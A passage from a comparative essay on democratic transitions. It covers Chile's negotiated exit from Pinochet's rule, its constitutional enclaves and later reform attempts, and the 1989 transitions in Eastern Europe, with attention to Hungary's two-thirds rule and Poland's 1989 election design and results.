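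Montes and Vial give several reasons why Pinochet accepted the result. He had expected to win, he had insisted for years that everyone must respect the constitution, and Chile's export-based economy was vulnerable to sanctions. The other commanders were also less committed to him than they had seemed. Fernando Matthei, the head of the air force, told reporters on the night of the vote that the opposition had won. The protests had not overthrown the regime, but the parties had rebuilt themselves during those years, partly through union and student elections, and could now organize a national campaign.

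### The bargain of 1989

Pinochet's defeat meant free elections in December 1989, but under a constitution written on the assumption that he would win. The Concertación wanted to amend it before the elections. Until the new Congress met, the four members of the junta could approve amendments and send them to a plebiscite. Afterward, amending some chapters would require large majorities in two successive Congresses.

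The government had its own reasons to negotiate. According to Country Studies' *The Constitutional Reforms of 1989*, the government's soft-liners argued that a deal would preserve the core of the constitution and give it the legitimacy it lacked. The armed forces wanted better protection from a hostile president. National Renewal, the main right-wing party, was also willing to work with the opposition, so hard-liners had to worry that the two might later dismantle the constitution together.

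No more than thirty people took an active part in the negotiations. Ten experts from the Concertación and National Renewal kept changing their meeting places to avoid the press, and in April they proposed abolishing almost all appointed senators and electing Congress by proportional representation. The government refused. Pinochet resisted even smaller changes until his interior minister, Carlos Cáceres, threatened to resign and other commanders backed the minister. Talks broke down in early May, and National Renewal then brokered a compromise. On July 30, 85.7% of voters approved a package of 54 amendments.

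The package replaced the ban on Marxist parties with a narrower rule against threatening the democratic order. It also dropped the requirement that two successive Congresses approve certain constitutional amendments, raised the number of elected senators from 26 to 38, and added a civilian to the military-dominated National Security Council. In return, the armed forces gained a law on their promotions, training and finances that Congress could change only with a four-sevenths vote in each chamber.

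Heiss and Navia (2007), in *You Win Some, You Lose Some*, describe this as a trade in which the military gave up ideological controls for greater autonomy. They argue that the opposition could accept or reject the government's proposals but not modify them. Montes and Vial's account suggests that the opposition had a little more leverage. The Concertación rejected an offer in April that kept the two-Congress rule, and the offer it accepted in May did not include that rule.

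Montes and Vial think the opposition's leaders were too cautious and might have obtained more, because Pinochet probably lacked the support to halt the transition, though nobody could be sure at the time. They also see a self-interested motive for accepting less. The Concertación expected to govern and wanted to keep investment high and wage demands low. If it did not control the Senate, it could blame its opponents there for disappointing its supporters.

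### The enclaves

The Concertación's candidate, the Christian Democrat Patricio Aylwin, won the presidency with 55% of the vote and took office in March 1990. He inherited these protections for the old regime and its supporters.

| Protection | How it worked in 1990 | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Designated senators | Nine unelected senators, including former commanders and judges, sat with 38 elected ones | Abolished in 2005; the last left in March 2006 |
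| National Security Council | Four commanders and four civilians could give formal opinions on threats to security or the constitutional order | Purely advisory since 2005 |
| Protected commanders | The president needed the Council's agreement to dismiss a commander | Abolished in 2005 |
| Supermajority laws | Four-sevenths to change laws on subjects such as elections, education and the military; three-fifths or two-thirds to amend the constitution | Lowered in 2022 and 2023 |
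| Copper law | The military received 10% of the state copper company's export revenue to buy weapons | Repealed in 2019 |
| Amnesty decree | A 1978 decree covered crimes from September 1973 to March 1978 | Still on the books, but courts began setting it aside in 1998 |
| Two-member districts | Each district elected two members of Congress | Replaced in 2015 |

The protections reinforced one another. The Concertación won 22 of the 38 elected Senate seats, but the right's 16 senators and the nine designated senators could outvote it by 25 to 22. It needed 27 votes to change any law that required a four-sevenths majority, including the law on the armed forces.

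Dismissing a commander took five of the Council's eight votes, so a president with the support of every civilian member still needed another commander's vote. In 1994 President Eduardo Frei asked the head of the national police, Rodolfo Stange, to resign after a judge accused him of obstructing a murder investigation. Stange refused and stayed in office for more than a year. Pinochet, who had warned that he would act if anyone touched "his men," commanded the army until March 1998 and then became a senator for life.

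### Half the seats for a third of the vote

Under the binomial system, each list could run two candidates in a two-member district, and officials added their votes together. The leading list won both seats only if it had more than twice as many votes as the runner-up. Otherwise, the top two lists won one seat each.

If only two lists compete and they win 65% and 35%, each gets one seat, because 65 is less than twice 35. If they win 67% and 33%, the leading list gets both seats, because 67 is more than twice 33. A list with just over a third of the vote in every district could therefore win half of Congress, and its opponents would gain no seats by raising their share from 51% to 66%.

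A third list made it even easier for the runner-up to win a seat. If the third list took 10%, the two larger lists would share 90%, and the runner-up would need just over 30%. The third list usually won nothing. If the lists took 36%, 34% and 30%, for example, the first two would win one seat each. The Communists won no seats until they made an electoral pact with the Concertación in 2009.

The junta settled the district boundaries in 1989, when it already knew where Pinochet had done well in the plebiscite. In one Santiago Senate race that December, the Concertación's candidates, Andrés Zaldívar and Ricardo Lagos, each won about 31%. Jaime Guzmán, a lawyer who had helped design the 1980 constitution, won 17%. The Concertación's list needed double the right's total to win both seats and fell slightly short, so Guzmán took the second seat and Lagos lost.

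### How the guarantees ended

Concertación governments tried at least four times in the 1990s to remove the main enclaves, but right-wing votes blocked them each time. Courts acted sooner on the amnesty. They had long used it to close cases, but a 1997 reform enlarged the Supreme Court and changed how its judges were appointed. In September 1998 the court reopened the case of Pedro Poblete, whom the secret police had abducted in 1974, on the grounds that the Geneva Conventions prevented an amnesty. The following year it accepted that a disappearance can be a continuing crime, an argument Brazilian prosecutors would later use.

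British police arrested Pinochet in London in October 1998 at Spain's request. The arrest came a month after the Poblete ruling, so it cannot have caused the change in the court. But it weakened his authority at home and encouraged further cases. Britain sent him back in 2000 because of his health, and Chile's courts stripped him of immunity. He died in 2006 without being convicted.

The right also began to lose its advantage in the Senate. From 1998, elected presidents could fill some of the designated seats, and former presidents who had served a full six-year term became senators for life. Frei joined in 2000, and his successor, Lagos, was due to follow in 2006. In July 2000, right-wing senators themselves proposed abolishing the unelected seats. Four years later, American investigators revealed Pinochet's secret accounts at Riggs Bank in Washington, which made him harder to defend.

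Congress approved the main reform in 2005. Presidents regained the power to dismiss military commanders, and Lagos's signature replaced Pinochet's on the constitution. Montes and Vial conclude that reform depended more on politicians' changing interests than on democratic principle, and the timing supports their conclusion.

Most of the guarantees ended after the military's power declined, which fits Fearon and Francois's theory better than the amnesties in Spain and Brazil do. Country Studies argues that in the short term the guarantees probably made the transition easier, because the right would otherwise have been more likely to conspire with the army. Nobody can test this directly, but no coup followed.

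The binomial system survived the 2005 reform because it benefited civilians in both coalitions, protecting the right from a heavy defeat and giving many Concertación incumbents safe seats. Student protests in 2011 increased the pressure for political change, and Michelle Bachelet's center-left coalition won the 2013 election comfortably. In 2015, with help from independents and dissidents from the right, it reached the three-fifths majority needed to replace the binomial system. The new system elected 155 deputies by proportional representation in districts of three to eight seats.

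The copper law lasted until September 2019. High copper prices had made the fund very large, and journalists had exposed officers who stole from it. Congress moved the military's weapons spending into a public fund with more outside control.

### October 2019 and a new pact

Many Chileans still objected to the constitution because a dictatorship had written it and it left much of health care, education and pensions to private providers. Bachelet tried to replace it during her second term and failed. According to estimates cited in a discussion on WUSF (2023), the richest tenth of Chileans owned about 80% of the country's wealth, and the poorest half had more debts than assets.

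In October 2019, a 30-peso increase in Santiago's subway fare set off protests that spread across the country. Rioters burned subway stations, the government put soldiers on the streets, and about thirty people died. More than a million people marched in Santiago on October 25. Police and soldiers injured thousands of protesters, and prosecutors later charged some of the police and soldiers responsible.

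Party leaders negotiated through the night and announced an agreement on November 15. Voters would decide whether they wanted a new constitution and who should write it, and would later accept or reject the text. The drafting body would write the text from scratch, but two-thirds of its members would have to approve each article. The Communists refused to sign, and Gabriel Boric, a left-wing deputy and future president, signed without his party's backing.

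Four weeks of mobilization had forced the right to give up a constitution it had defended for thirty years, but party leaders still controlled the procedure. Couso (2024), in *Chile's Failed Attempt to Get a New Constitution*, describes the negotiations as a way to channel the uprising through institutions. The two-thirds rule was the conservatives' main protection, because they were used to winning well over a third of the seats.

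In October 2020, 78% of voters chose to have a new constitution, and a similar share wanted a fully elected convention to write it. The convention had equal numbers of men and women and reserved seats for Indigenous peoples. The right had counted on winning at least the 52 of 155 seats it needed to block an article, but it won only 37.

### Why voters rejected both drafts

The convention's draft declared Chile a "plurinational" state, replaced the Senate with a chamber of regions, and included a right to abortion. In September 2022, 62% of voters rejected it. Alemán and Navia, in *Chile's Failed Constitution*, blame the defeat on a text too radical for most Chileans, inexperienced convention members who did not correct their mistakes, and the falling popularity of Boric, who had become president that March.

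Voting was compulsory in 2022 but not in 2020, so people who had stayed home in 2020 contributed to the draft constitution's defeat. They cannot account for all of it, because about 5.9 million people had voted for a new constitution in 2020 and only about 4.9 million voted for the draft.

The parties then negotiated another process with tighter limits. Congress appointed 24 experts to prepare a text, and an elected council of 51 could change it by a three-fifths vote. The right won 34 council seats in May 2023, including 23 for José Antonio Kast's Republican Party, which had opposed replacing the constitution. The council added conservative provisions on abortion, immigration and taxes. Nearly 56% of voters rejected the proposed constitution in December 2023.

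The two drafts had opposite politics, but in both cases the losing side had too few seats to force a compromise. The right was 15 seats short of a veto in the convention, and the left and the Indigenous representative together were four seats short of one in the council. Karl expected lasting settlements to combine broad participation with compromise, and the convention achieved much more participation than compromise. The experts' original text had support from left and right, but voters never voted on it, so Chile does not show whether a negotiated draft would have passed.

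### The constitution and the prisoners in 2026

The 1980 constitution therefore remains in force. It still gives the president the sole right to propose laws on taxes and spending, and it keeps the Constitutional Tribunal and strong protection for property. It is now easier to amend because Congress lowered the threshold for all amendments to four-sevenths in August 2022, partly to reassure voters that reform would continue if the first draft failed. In January 2023, Congress also reduced the requirement for ordinary legislation on protected subjects from four-sevenths to a majority of all members.

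*If You Can Fix It, Why Replace it?* argues that Chileans should be proud of having built a working democracy despite a constitution designed for military supervision. The argument is persuasive about the military enclaves, which are gone. It is a weaker answer to people who object to the constitution's origins, because no amendment can change who wrote it.

Kast, an admirer of Pinochet, won the presidency in December 2025. The Buenos Aires Times (2026) reported that he chose two of Pinochet's former lawyers as ministers, Fernando Barros for defense and Fernando Rabat for justice. Kast had promised pardons for former soldiers and police. Some are serving sentences for crimes under the dictatorship, many of them in Punta Peuco, a special prison. Others are serving sentences for violence during the 2019 protests.

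Kast has been slower to act on pardons than his supporters hoped. The government received 182 pardon requests between March 11 and October 8, 2026, and had decided only one, which it rejected, according to La Prensa Austral's *182 condenados esperan el perdón del Presidente Kast* (2026). The justice ministry would not say how many concerned the dictatorship. La Prensa Austral's *Las crisis complican a Kast* (2026) reported that some of his allies now expect a decision in 2027. *Kast ante los indultos* (Del Valle, 2026) put public opposition to pardons at 59%.

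El Clarín de Chile's *Caso Rabat* (2026) describes three former agents, convicted of crimes including kidnapping and torture, who went free without a pardon after the ministry cut their sentences by 8 to 19 months. Rabat, who had signed two of the decrees, said court rulings obliged the ministry to reduce the sentences of prisoners who met the legal requirements. Critics suspect a disguised pardon, but nobody has shown that the government changed its policy to help these men.

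Similar reductions for people who had sexually abused children caused a larger scandal, and the opposition tried to impeach Rabat over both sets of reductions. The impeachment failed in the lower house on November 30, with 75 votes in favor of the 77 required, 69 against and nine abstentions (CNN Chile, *Cámara rechaza acusación constitucional contra Fernando Rabat*, 2026). Rabat then called for the repeal of the sentence-reduction law (Cooperativa, *Rabat tras zafar de la AC*, 2026).

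Congress may also let prisoners over 70 leave prison on health grounds. The Senate gave initial approval to a bill that would allow this, by 23 votes to 22, days before Kast took office. El Ciudadano's *Sex Offender Father's Conviction Sparks Debate* notes that the bill would benefit inmates of Punta Peuco. Meanwhile, FIDH's *Chile* (2026) reported that in December 2025 the Supreme Court increased sentences for dictatorship crimes and stopped judges from shortening them because of the time that had passed, following a ruling by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights.

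## Comparing the 1989 transitions: speed of collapse and quality of settlement

Chile's opposition bargained with a dictator who still controlled the army after he lost the vote. In Eastern Europe in 1989, communist governments lost power so quickly that negotiators often could not tell how much the other side still had. In *The Magic Lantern*, Timothy Garton Ash recalls telling the dissident Václav Havel in a Prague pub on November 23 that change had taken ten years in Poland, ten months in Hungary and ten weeks in East Germany, and that perhaps it would take ten days in Czechoslovakia. It took twenty-four days, as Johnson notes. By mid-December, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989), people in the region were predicting ten hours or ten minutes for Romania.

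The figure of ten years for Poland counts from the founding of Solidarity in 1980, so it measures the length of the opposition's struggle rather than the negotiations. *Mapping Eastern Europe*, a chapter of Elster, Offe and Preuss's 1998 book on post-communist institutions, uses a more consistent measure, the time from the first open challenge to the regime until the first fully free election. That took about 32 months in Poland, 12 in Hungary, 8 in Bulgaria, 7 in Czechoslovakia and 5 in Romania. By the same measure, East Germany took about 6.

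Later transitions were faster partly because each collapse helped cause the next. Liebich notes in *The transition in East-Central Europe* that Hungary let thousands of East Germans leave for the West in September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall fell. The kind of regime also affected the speed. Polish and Hungarian communists had experimented with reform and were used to dealing with critics. The East German and Czechoslovak leaders had refused to reform or deal with critics, and they had little to offer once crowds filled the streets and Moscow would not send troops. Comparing fast and slow transitions therefore also involves comparing rigid and reforming regimes.

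### Who negotiated, and for whom

| Country | Who negotiated | When | What they settled | Full constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Communist government and Solidarity | February–April 1989 | Legal status for Solidarity, a partly free election, a new presidency | 1997, after an interim text in 1992 |
| Hungary | Communist party, opposition groups, and social organizations close to the party | June–September 1989 | Free elections and a rewritten constitution | Old text transformed in October 1989, replaced in 2011 |
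| East Germany | Old ruling-bloc parties and new civic groups | December 1989–March 1990 | An election date and a draft constitution, which the new parliament ignored | None; it joined West Germany in October 1990 |
| Czechoslovakia | Federal government, Civic Forum and its Slovak partner | About two weeks in late 1989 | A new government and changes in parliament | 1992, one for each successor state |
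| Bulgaria | Communist party and Union of Democratic Forces | January–May 1990 | Election of an assembly to write a constitution | July 1991 |
| Romania | No talks before the regime fell | – | – | December 1991 |

Only Solidarity could plausibly claim to speak for much of its society. Elster and his co-authors call it the one opposition with deep social roots and describe the others as weak and fragmented. Hungary's anticommunist groups had only hundreds of members when talks began, according to *The Fourth Wave of Democracy and Dictatorship* (McFaul 2002). In Czechoslovakia, little-known dissidents gained authority from daily rallies and a brief general strike. East Germany's civic groups had led the protests, but the alliance that included the best-known of them won only 2.9% of the vote in March 1990. In Romania, the National Salvation Front declared itself in charge. It included some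 dissidents at first, but former communist officials dominated it.

*Constitutionalism in Eastern Europe* counts East Germany and Czechoslovakia among five countries that negotiated their transitions at round tables. Both did hold such talks, but their rulers had already lost control when the talks began, and McFaul sees no pact in either country.

### Early bargains and hasty ones

In February 1989 neither side in Poland knew its own strength. There had been no free election for decades and no recent mass demonstrations, and nobody could be sure what the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, would tolerate. Solidarity mainly wanted to be legal again. The communists reserved 65% of the lower house for themselves and their allies and designed a presidency for their leader, General Wojciech Jaruzelski.

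Solidarity won almost every seat it could contest in June 1989, and by September one of its advisers, Tadeusz Mazowiecki, was prime minister. Jaruzelski gave up the presidency in December 1990, and Poles elected a fully free parliament in October 1991. The communists' main guarantees had lasted about two and a half years. McFaul suggests that a pact signed in 1981, when Leonid Brezhnev still led the Soviet Union, would have protected the communists for much longer.

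The presidency, one part of the bargain, caused trouble after its original purpose had gone. Munck and Leff (1997), in *Modes of Transition and Democratization*, trace years of conflict to the office, whose powers the negotiators had left vague. Lech Wałęsa, Solidarity's leader, won it by popular vote in 1990 and could threaten to veto any constitution that the half-free parliament wrote. The interim "Little Constitution" of October 1992 did not settle the dispute over the president's powers. De Raadt (2009), in *Contested Constitutions*, describes how Wałęsa and the prime minister, Waldemar Pawlak, each claimed a say in choosing the head of the police in 1994. Parliament removed Pawlak the following March. Poland did not adopt a full constitution until 1997, after Wałęsa had lost office.

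Bozoki (2000) observes that Hungarian negotiators had an easier task because they began just after the Polish election. The Hungarian communists got no reserved seats, but they still wanted voters to choose a president before the parliamentary election, because their candidate was better known than anyone in the opposition. The largest opposition group, the Democratic Forum, accepted this order. The Free Democrats and Fidesz, then a party of young liberals, refused to sign the agreement and forced a referendum in November 1989, which they narrowly won. The presidential vote therefore had to wait until after the parliamentary election, and the communists lost their best chance of keeping a powerful office.

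Poland's bargain was weak because it came early, when its negotiators knew less than the Hungarians later did about how unpopular the communists were. The Polish negotiators did not rush. They talked for about two months, only a month less than the Hungarians.

Czechoslovakia is a better example of haste. Munck and Leff describe two weeks in which the opposition made demands, the government evaded them, the opposition demanded more and the government gave in. The talks dealt with who would hold office and left the institutions for later. The country kept its communist constitution, which gave Czech and Slovak deputies separate vetoes over amendments. These vetoes had meant little while one party controlled all the deputies. After the free election of June 1990, they made it very hard to agree on a new federation, and the country split in January 1993.

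Elster and his colleagues argue that such hurried choices had large effects because communism had left few organized interests that could correct an early mistake. A decision made for passing reasons could therefore shape the new order. They contrast this with revolutions in which an established class takes over the state. One of their examples is Civic Forum's decision to limit the first parliament to two years, although this served nobody's strategic interest. Two years proved too short to settle relations between Czechs and Slovaks.

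The two states that disappeared, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, were the two whose regimes fell without negotiating new institutions. This may not be simple cause and effect, since a regime in a state with weak national foundations has less to bargain with. Slovak grievances were also decades old, and a longer round table might not have resolved them.

### Did slower drafting produce better constitutions?

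De Raadt's data allow a rough test. He counted disputes from 1989 to 2005 in which politicians openly disagreed about the rules governing presidents, governments, parliaments and constitutional courts. He also scored how open each constitution-making process was, from 0 for a communist parliament amending an old text to 5 for an elected assembly whose new text went to a referendum. The table shows his figures alongside the time from the first open challenge, as Elster and his colleagues date it, to the adoption of each text.

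| Country | Months to constitution | Openness (0–5) | Disputes in the next five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary (1989) | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Bulgaria (1991) | 21 | 4 | 19 |
| Romania (1991) | 23 | 5 | 5 |
| Slovakia (1992) | 33 | 2 | 18 |
| Czech Republic (1992) | 37 | 2 | 6 |
| Poland (1992, interim) | 44 | 1 | 10 |

In these cases, neither the speed nor the openness of constitution-making predicts the number of disputes that followed. Hungary had the fastest and most closed process and the fewest disputes. Slovakia gives some support to the case against haste, because its parliament wrote the constitution in just over three months and left some points unclear, such as whether a deputy could also be a minister. But the Czechs elected their drafters in the same month as the Slovaks, finished only a few months later and had a third as many disputes.

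De Raadt attributes the disputes to vague wording combined with bitter politics. Twelve of Bulgaria's nineteen disputes occurred in 1995, when former communists had returned to government and were fighting an anticommunist president. Poland and Slovakia had similar confrontations over economic reform.

His count measures disputes among politicians, not the quality or durability of a constitution. The Bulgarian, Romanian, Czech and Slovak constitutions are all still in force, and the Poles always meant theirs to be temporary. Hungary's was the least disputed, but it is the only one that a single party discarded.

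### Hungary's two-thirds rule

Hungary's parliament, elected under one-party rule in 1985, passed the round table's constitutional amendments almost word for word, and they took effect on October 23, 1989. They changed nearly every important provision of the 1949 communist constitution, establishing a parliamentary republic with competing parties and a strong constitutional court. A new preamble described the text as provisional until the country adopted a new constitution.

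The negotiators kept the old amendment rule, under which two-thirds of the members of the single chamber could change any part of the constitution. They also required a two-thirds vote for a long list of ordinary laws, so that no government could tamper with basic rights on its own. After the spring 1990 election, the Democratic Forum's leader, József Antall, formed a coalition with about 60% of the seats, too few to pass many of the laws he needed.

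In April he made a private deal with the Free Democrats, the second-largest party. They agreed to shorten the list of laws that required a two-thirds majority and to let parliament dismiss a prime minister only by electing a successor at the same time. In return, a Free Democrat, the writer Árpád Göncz, became president. This was Hungary's second pact, now between two parties that had opposed the communists. It made the country easier to govern and left the rule for amending the constitution unchanged.

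Hungary's requirement of a two-thirds majority to amend the constitution protected it only while no single camp could win that many seats. The election law made such a victory possible by giving large parties a much larger share of seats than of votes. A coalition of Socialists and Free Democrats won 72% of the seats in 1994 but chose not to impose a constitution. It added a requirement that four-fifths of deputies approve the procedure for drafting a new one, and by 1997 the attempt had failed.

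In 2010 Fidesz, by then a right-wing party under Viktor Orbán, won about 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats with its Christian Democratic ally. Its deputies repealed the four-fifths requirement. This took only a two-thirds vote because the requirement did not apply to its own repeal. In April 2011 they passed a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, by 262 votes to 44. The Socialists and the greens boycotted the vote, and there was no referendum. In a thesis comparing the two constitutions, Vamos finds that the 2011 one was flawed in both how it was made and what it says, while the content of the 1989 one at least met democratic standards.

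Hungary's Fundamental Law kept the two-thirds rule for constitutional amendments and required the same majority, among deputies present, for laws on many subjects. Fidesz could therefore change these laws as long as it kept winning two-thirds of the seats, but an ordinary majority would not be enough for an opponent to do so. By April 2025, Orbán's coalition had amended its own constitution fifteen times.

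In April 2026 Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, defeated Orbán, and his Tisza party won more than two-thirds of the seats. Without that majority, he would have had to govern under Fidesz's protected laws. Instead his party gained the power to rewrite the constitution without the opposition, as Fidesz had done. The election did not in itself make that power harder to use.

A two-thirds threshold for amending the constitution is not unusually low. Portugal has the same one, but under proportional representation no single party there has reached it. Hungary's negotiators combined the threshold with an election law that could turn half the votes into two-thirds of the seats. Haste may be partly to blame, because they expected the constitution to be replaced soon, but Hungarian politicians had twenty years to fix the problem.

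### Balance or imbalance?

Przeworski and others expected democracy to emerge from a stalemate, since parties unsure of their strength will accept rules that protect the loser. McFaul argues that the reverse happened after communism. He compared countries from Poland to Mongolia by their first competitive legislative elections, most of them held between 1989 and 1992. He classed the balance of power as favoring the challengers if noncommunists won more than 60% of the vote, as favoring the old regime if the communists or their direct successors did, and as even otherwise. He then looked at how Freedom House rated each country in 2000.

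| Balance of power | Usual result by 2000 | Examples | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challengers ahead | Democracy | Poland, Hungary, Czech Republic, Baltic states | Armenia, Bosnia, Georgia |
| Old regime ahead | Dictatorship | Belarus, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Turkmenistan, Kyrgyzstan | Romania |
| Balanced | Unstable regimes, some partly democratic | Russia, Ukraine, Moldova, Tajikistan | Mongolia and Bulgaria, which did better |

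He concludes that democracy came fastest and was most stable in countries where democrats were strong enough to dictate the rules. Where the two sides were evenly matched, each was tempted to think it could win. In Russia, President Boris Yeltsin and his opponents fought in the streets of Moscow in 1993, and in Tajikistan about 50,000 people died in the first year of a civil war.

Some of McFaul's coding depends on judgment. The communists clearly won Tajikistan's 1990 election, but he treats the country as balanced because its elite soon split. He describes Bulgaria as balanced in one passage and as having very powerful old rulers in another. By his 60% rule it should count as balanced, since the former communists won 53% of the seats. He also has no separate measure of whether the stronger side believed in democracy, although his theory depends on that belief. Georgia's first elected president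 had overwhelming support and turned out to be a militant nationalist, and an analyst can too easily decide afterward that such a winner was never a democrat.

Munck and Leff reach nearly the opposite conclusion about what helps. They classify seven transitions by who pushed for change and how far the two sides compromised or confronted each other. They ask how each route affected political competition, the new rules and politicians' willingness to accept them.

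| Route | Cases | Problem it left |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition works within the rulers' legal framework | Chile | Undemocratic restrictions |
| Rulers negotiate from strength | Brazil, Poland | Presidents and parliaments in conflict |
| Rulers negotiate from weakness | Hungary | Few serious ones |
| Rulers capitulate | Argentina, Czechoslovakia | Constitutional questions postponed until allies had become rivals |
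| Rulers open up to forestall the opposition | Bulgaria | One side too dominant, with little trust |

The paired cases are the most persuasive part of the comparison. Brazil and Poland had little in common except how their rulers negotiated, yet both ended up with a president facing a badly divided parliament. In Argentina the generals were too weak even to amend the constitution of 1853, so they restored it unchanged. The parties postponed the argument over a new constitution, much as the Czechs and Slovaks did.

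Both studies treat Hungary as a success but explain it differently. Munck and Leff credit the fairly even strength of rulers and opposition, which made them bargain seriously over institutions before the first election. McFaul says democrats imposed the new regime. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Munck and Leff are looking at the talks of summer 1989 and McFaul at the vote of March 1990. In Hungary, as in Poland, the negotiators compromised while unsure of their strength, and the election winners later discarded the terms they disliked.

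Hungary's experience after 2010 is hard to reconcile with either account. Munck and Leff thought Hungary's route left fewer problems than any other and Bulgaria's was the least promising. McFaul argued that the choice of institutions hardly matters if the powerful are committed to democracy, but Hungary's amendment rule and election law mattered a great deal once a party with fewer scruples about using them won.

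Neither study has enough cases to rule out other explanations. Munck and Leff sort seven countries into five routes, so three routes rest on a single example each. All seven countries also became democracies of some kind, so the comparison cannot show which routes lead to dictatorship. McFaul has many more cases, but most were Soviet republics or parts of Yugoslavia that became independent within a year or so of one another. Elster and his colleagues concede that with so few countries and so many variables, they cannot test causes in the strict sense. Their best controlled comparison is between the Czechs and Slovaks, who went through the same revolution and then had quite different politics in the 1990s.

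Geography is the harder problem for McFaul's argument. He finds that countries closer to Western Europe became more democratic, which he uses to explain why Romania and Bulgaria improved despite a poor start. He argues that location cannot fully explain the outcomes, since Poland was in nearly the same place a century earlier without becoming a democracy. But there was no European Union for Poland to join then. All eight countries that he counted as liberal democracies have since joined, as have Romania and Bulgaria, so the countries where democrats won decisively mostly also had the strongest outside reasons to remain democratic.

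## Election rules and first elections: what negotiators expected and what voters did

Most countries held their first free elections under rules that negotiators had written without knowing how people would vote. Under a *majority* rule, a candidate needs more than half the votes to win, if necessary in a runoff. Under a *proportional* rule, each district has several seats, which are divided among parties roughly in proportion to their votes. Poland's communists accepted majority voting for the new Senate in 1989, and their side won one of the 100 seats with about a quarter of the vote. Suárez's government chose a proportional rule for Spain's lower house in 1977, and his party won nearly half the seats with about a third of the vote.

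### Why doubtful parties should want proportional rules

The political scientist Stein Rokkan argued that many European countries gave up majority voting in the early twentieth century because conservatives and liberals wanted to limit their losses (summarized in Kaminski 2026, *Proportional representation primer*). As more workers gained the vote, these parties expected socialists to beat them in district after district. Proportional rules would at least let them keep a share of the seats, as in the Swedish bargain of 1907.

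Carles Boix refined this idea in 1999, arguing that the old parties switched to proportional rules only when socialists were strong and the old parties were about equal in size. If one of them was clearly larger, anti-socialist voters could rally behind it under the existing rules. Josep Colomer reversed the usual account of cause and effect, arguing that countries that already have many parties tend to choose proportional rules because no party can count on winning a majority. Proportional rules also help small parties survive. Arend Lijphart applied Rokkan's reasoning to Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland. Geddes compared Eastern Europe with Latin America, where many parties were older than the dictatorships and had a better idea of their support.

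A simple example shows when a party should choose proportional rules as insurance against defeat. Suppose a party thinks it is equally likely to win 60% or 30% of the vote in an election for 100 seats, and its support is the same everywhere. Under majority voting it would win all 100 seats or none, an average of 50. Under proportional rules it would win 60 or 30, an average of 45. A party that could survive losing every seat should prefer majority voting. A party whose leaders fear prison or the party's extinction should prefer proportional rules, which give it five fewer seats on average but guarantee at least 30. Leaders who are certain of winning 60% will see no reason to choose proportional rules.

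Communist regimes favored majority elections, and it was mostly the new leaders who introduced proportional ones, according to Kuusela's *Uuden vaalijärjestelmän valinta Itä-Euroopan maissa*. By the logic above, unpopular communist parties should have been the strongest supporters of proportional rules. "Strategic Fools," a 2005 article by Josephine Andrews and Robert Jackman, offers an explanation. Parties try to win as many seats as they can, but before a founding election they may not know who will run, how people will vote or how a given rule will turn votes into seats. Under such extreme uncertainty, they often choose rules that give them fewer seats than other rules would have.

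### Poland's four contests in one

Poland's negotiators divided the 1989 election into separate contests for the lower house, the Sejm, and the Senate.

| Contest | Seats | Who could run | How to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sejm, reserved districts | 264 | Members of the communist party or an allied party, depending on the seat | Majority, with a runoff |
| Sejm, national list | 35 | Leading figures on the government side, unopposed | Approval from at least half the voters, with no runoff |
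| Sejm, open districts | 161 | Candidates without a party, including Solidarity's | Majority, with a runoff |
| Senate | 100 | Anyone | Majority, with a runoff |

The government side therefore had 299 of the 460 Sejm seats before anyone voted. Aleksander Kwaśniewski, a young communist minister, proposed the free Senate election during private talks without consulting his colleagues. Jacqueline Hayden interviewed many of the negotiators a decade later. In *The Collapse of Communist Power in Poland*, she reports that one of them, the sociologist Jerzy Wiatr, recalled telling a colleague that the idea would be a disaster for the party.

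The party's negotiators worried more about the majority the Sejm would need to override a Senate veto. The rule required two-thirds, or 307 votes, eight more than the government side had. The communists had asked for three-fifths, which would have required only 276. Stanisław Ciosek, who said he had devised the division of seats, thought they could find the missing votes among Solidarity deputies who also belonged to the party. He considered the Senate unimportant.

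### What the communists expected

Andrzej Werblan, a former member of the Politburo, said party headquarters expected to win 64 of the 100 Senate seats. Other accounts say it expected about a third. IPN's *June elections the swan song of the Polish communism* reports that some officials, including Zygmunt Czarzasty, even feared winning by too much. The party wanted enough opposition in parliament to make the result look legitimate.

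The optimism came partly from polls that did not measure voting intentions. In January 1989, a state polling center asked whether the party served society well. About 26% said yes or "rather yes," and 54% said no or "rather no." The 26% was probably too high, because around 30% of people refused to take part in such surveys, many of them Solidarity supporters, and others doubted that their answers would stay secret. By May, polls showed 14% for the government side and 40% for Solidarity, with the rest undecided. Mieczysław Rakowski, the prime minister, told Hayden, "We were prisoners of our past," and admitted that the leaders had assumed the undecided would vote for them.

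Provincial party secretaries also promised victory in the countryside, where turnout in earlier elections had been high. Stanisław Gebethner, an expert who took part in the round-table working groups, pointed out that officials had often let one person vote for a whole family. The high turnout was therefore poor evidence of loyalty. When people voted, Solidarity had its strongest relative support in poor rural areas, where the Catholic Church campaigned for it.

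Several people warned the leadership. Gebethner proposed electing the Senate proportionally in 13 large districts. A Politburo member told him the idea was academically interesting, but that the provincial secretaries expected to win under the majority system. Werblan wrote to Rakowski on March 17 to propose the proportional system that Poland had used before the war. Wiatr suggested giving each voter a single vote, so that Solidarity might win one of a province's two Senate seats and the government side the other. According to Wiatr, General Jaruzelski was the main obstacle to both his proposal and Werblan's.

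*The Tailor of Marrakech* (Taagepera and Kaminski 2025) attributes Solidarity's victory partly to a lack of expert advice on election rules. Hayden's evidence suggests that the Communist party had advice and ignored it. Werblan's warning is in a dated letter that Rakowski later published, which makes it stronger evidence than interviews given ten years after the defeat, when people had an obvious reason to say they saw it coming.

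### What Polish voters did

Poles voted on June 4 by crossing out the names they did not want. In Warsaw, voters had to cross out at least 29 of 32 names for their Senate ballot to be valid. Solidarity ran 100 candidates for the 100 Senate seats and told supporters to cross out everyone else. The communist party ran 186 of its members, and in one province 17 of them split the vote.

| Contest | Solidarity: votes | Solidarity: seats | Government side: votes | Government side: seats |
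|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sejm, open districts | 71.3% | 161 | 21.4% | 0 |
| Senate | 65.2% | 99 | 25.8% | 1 |

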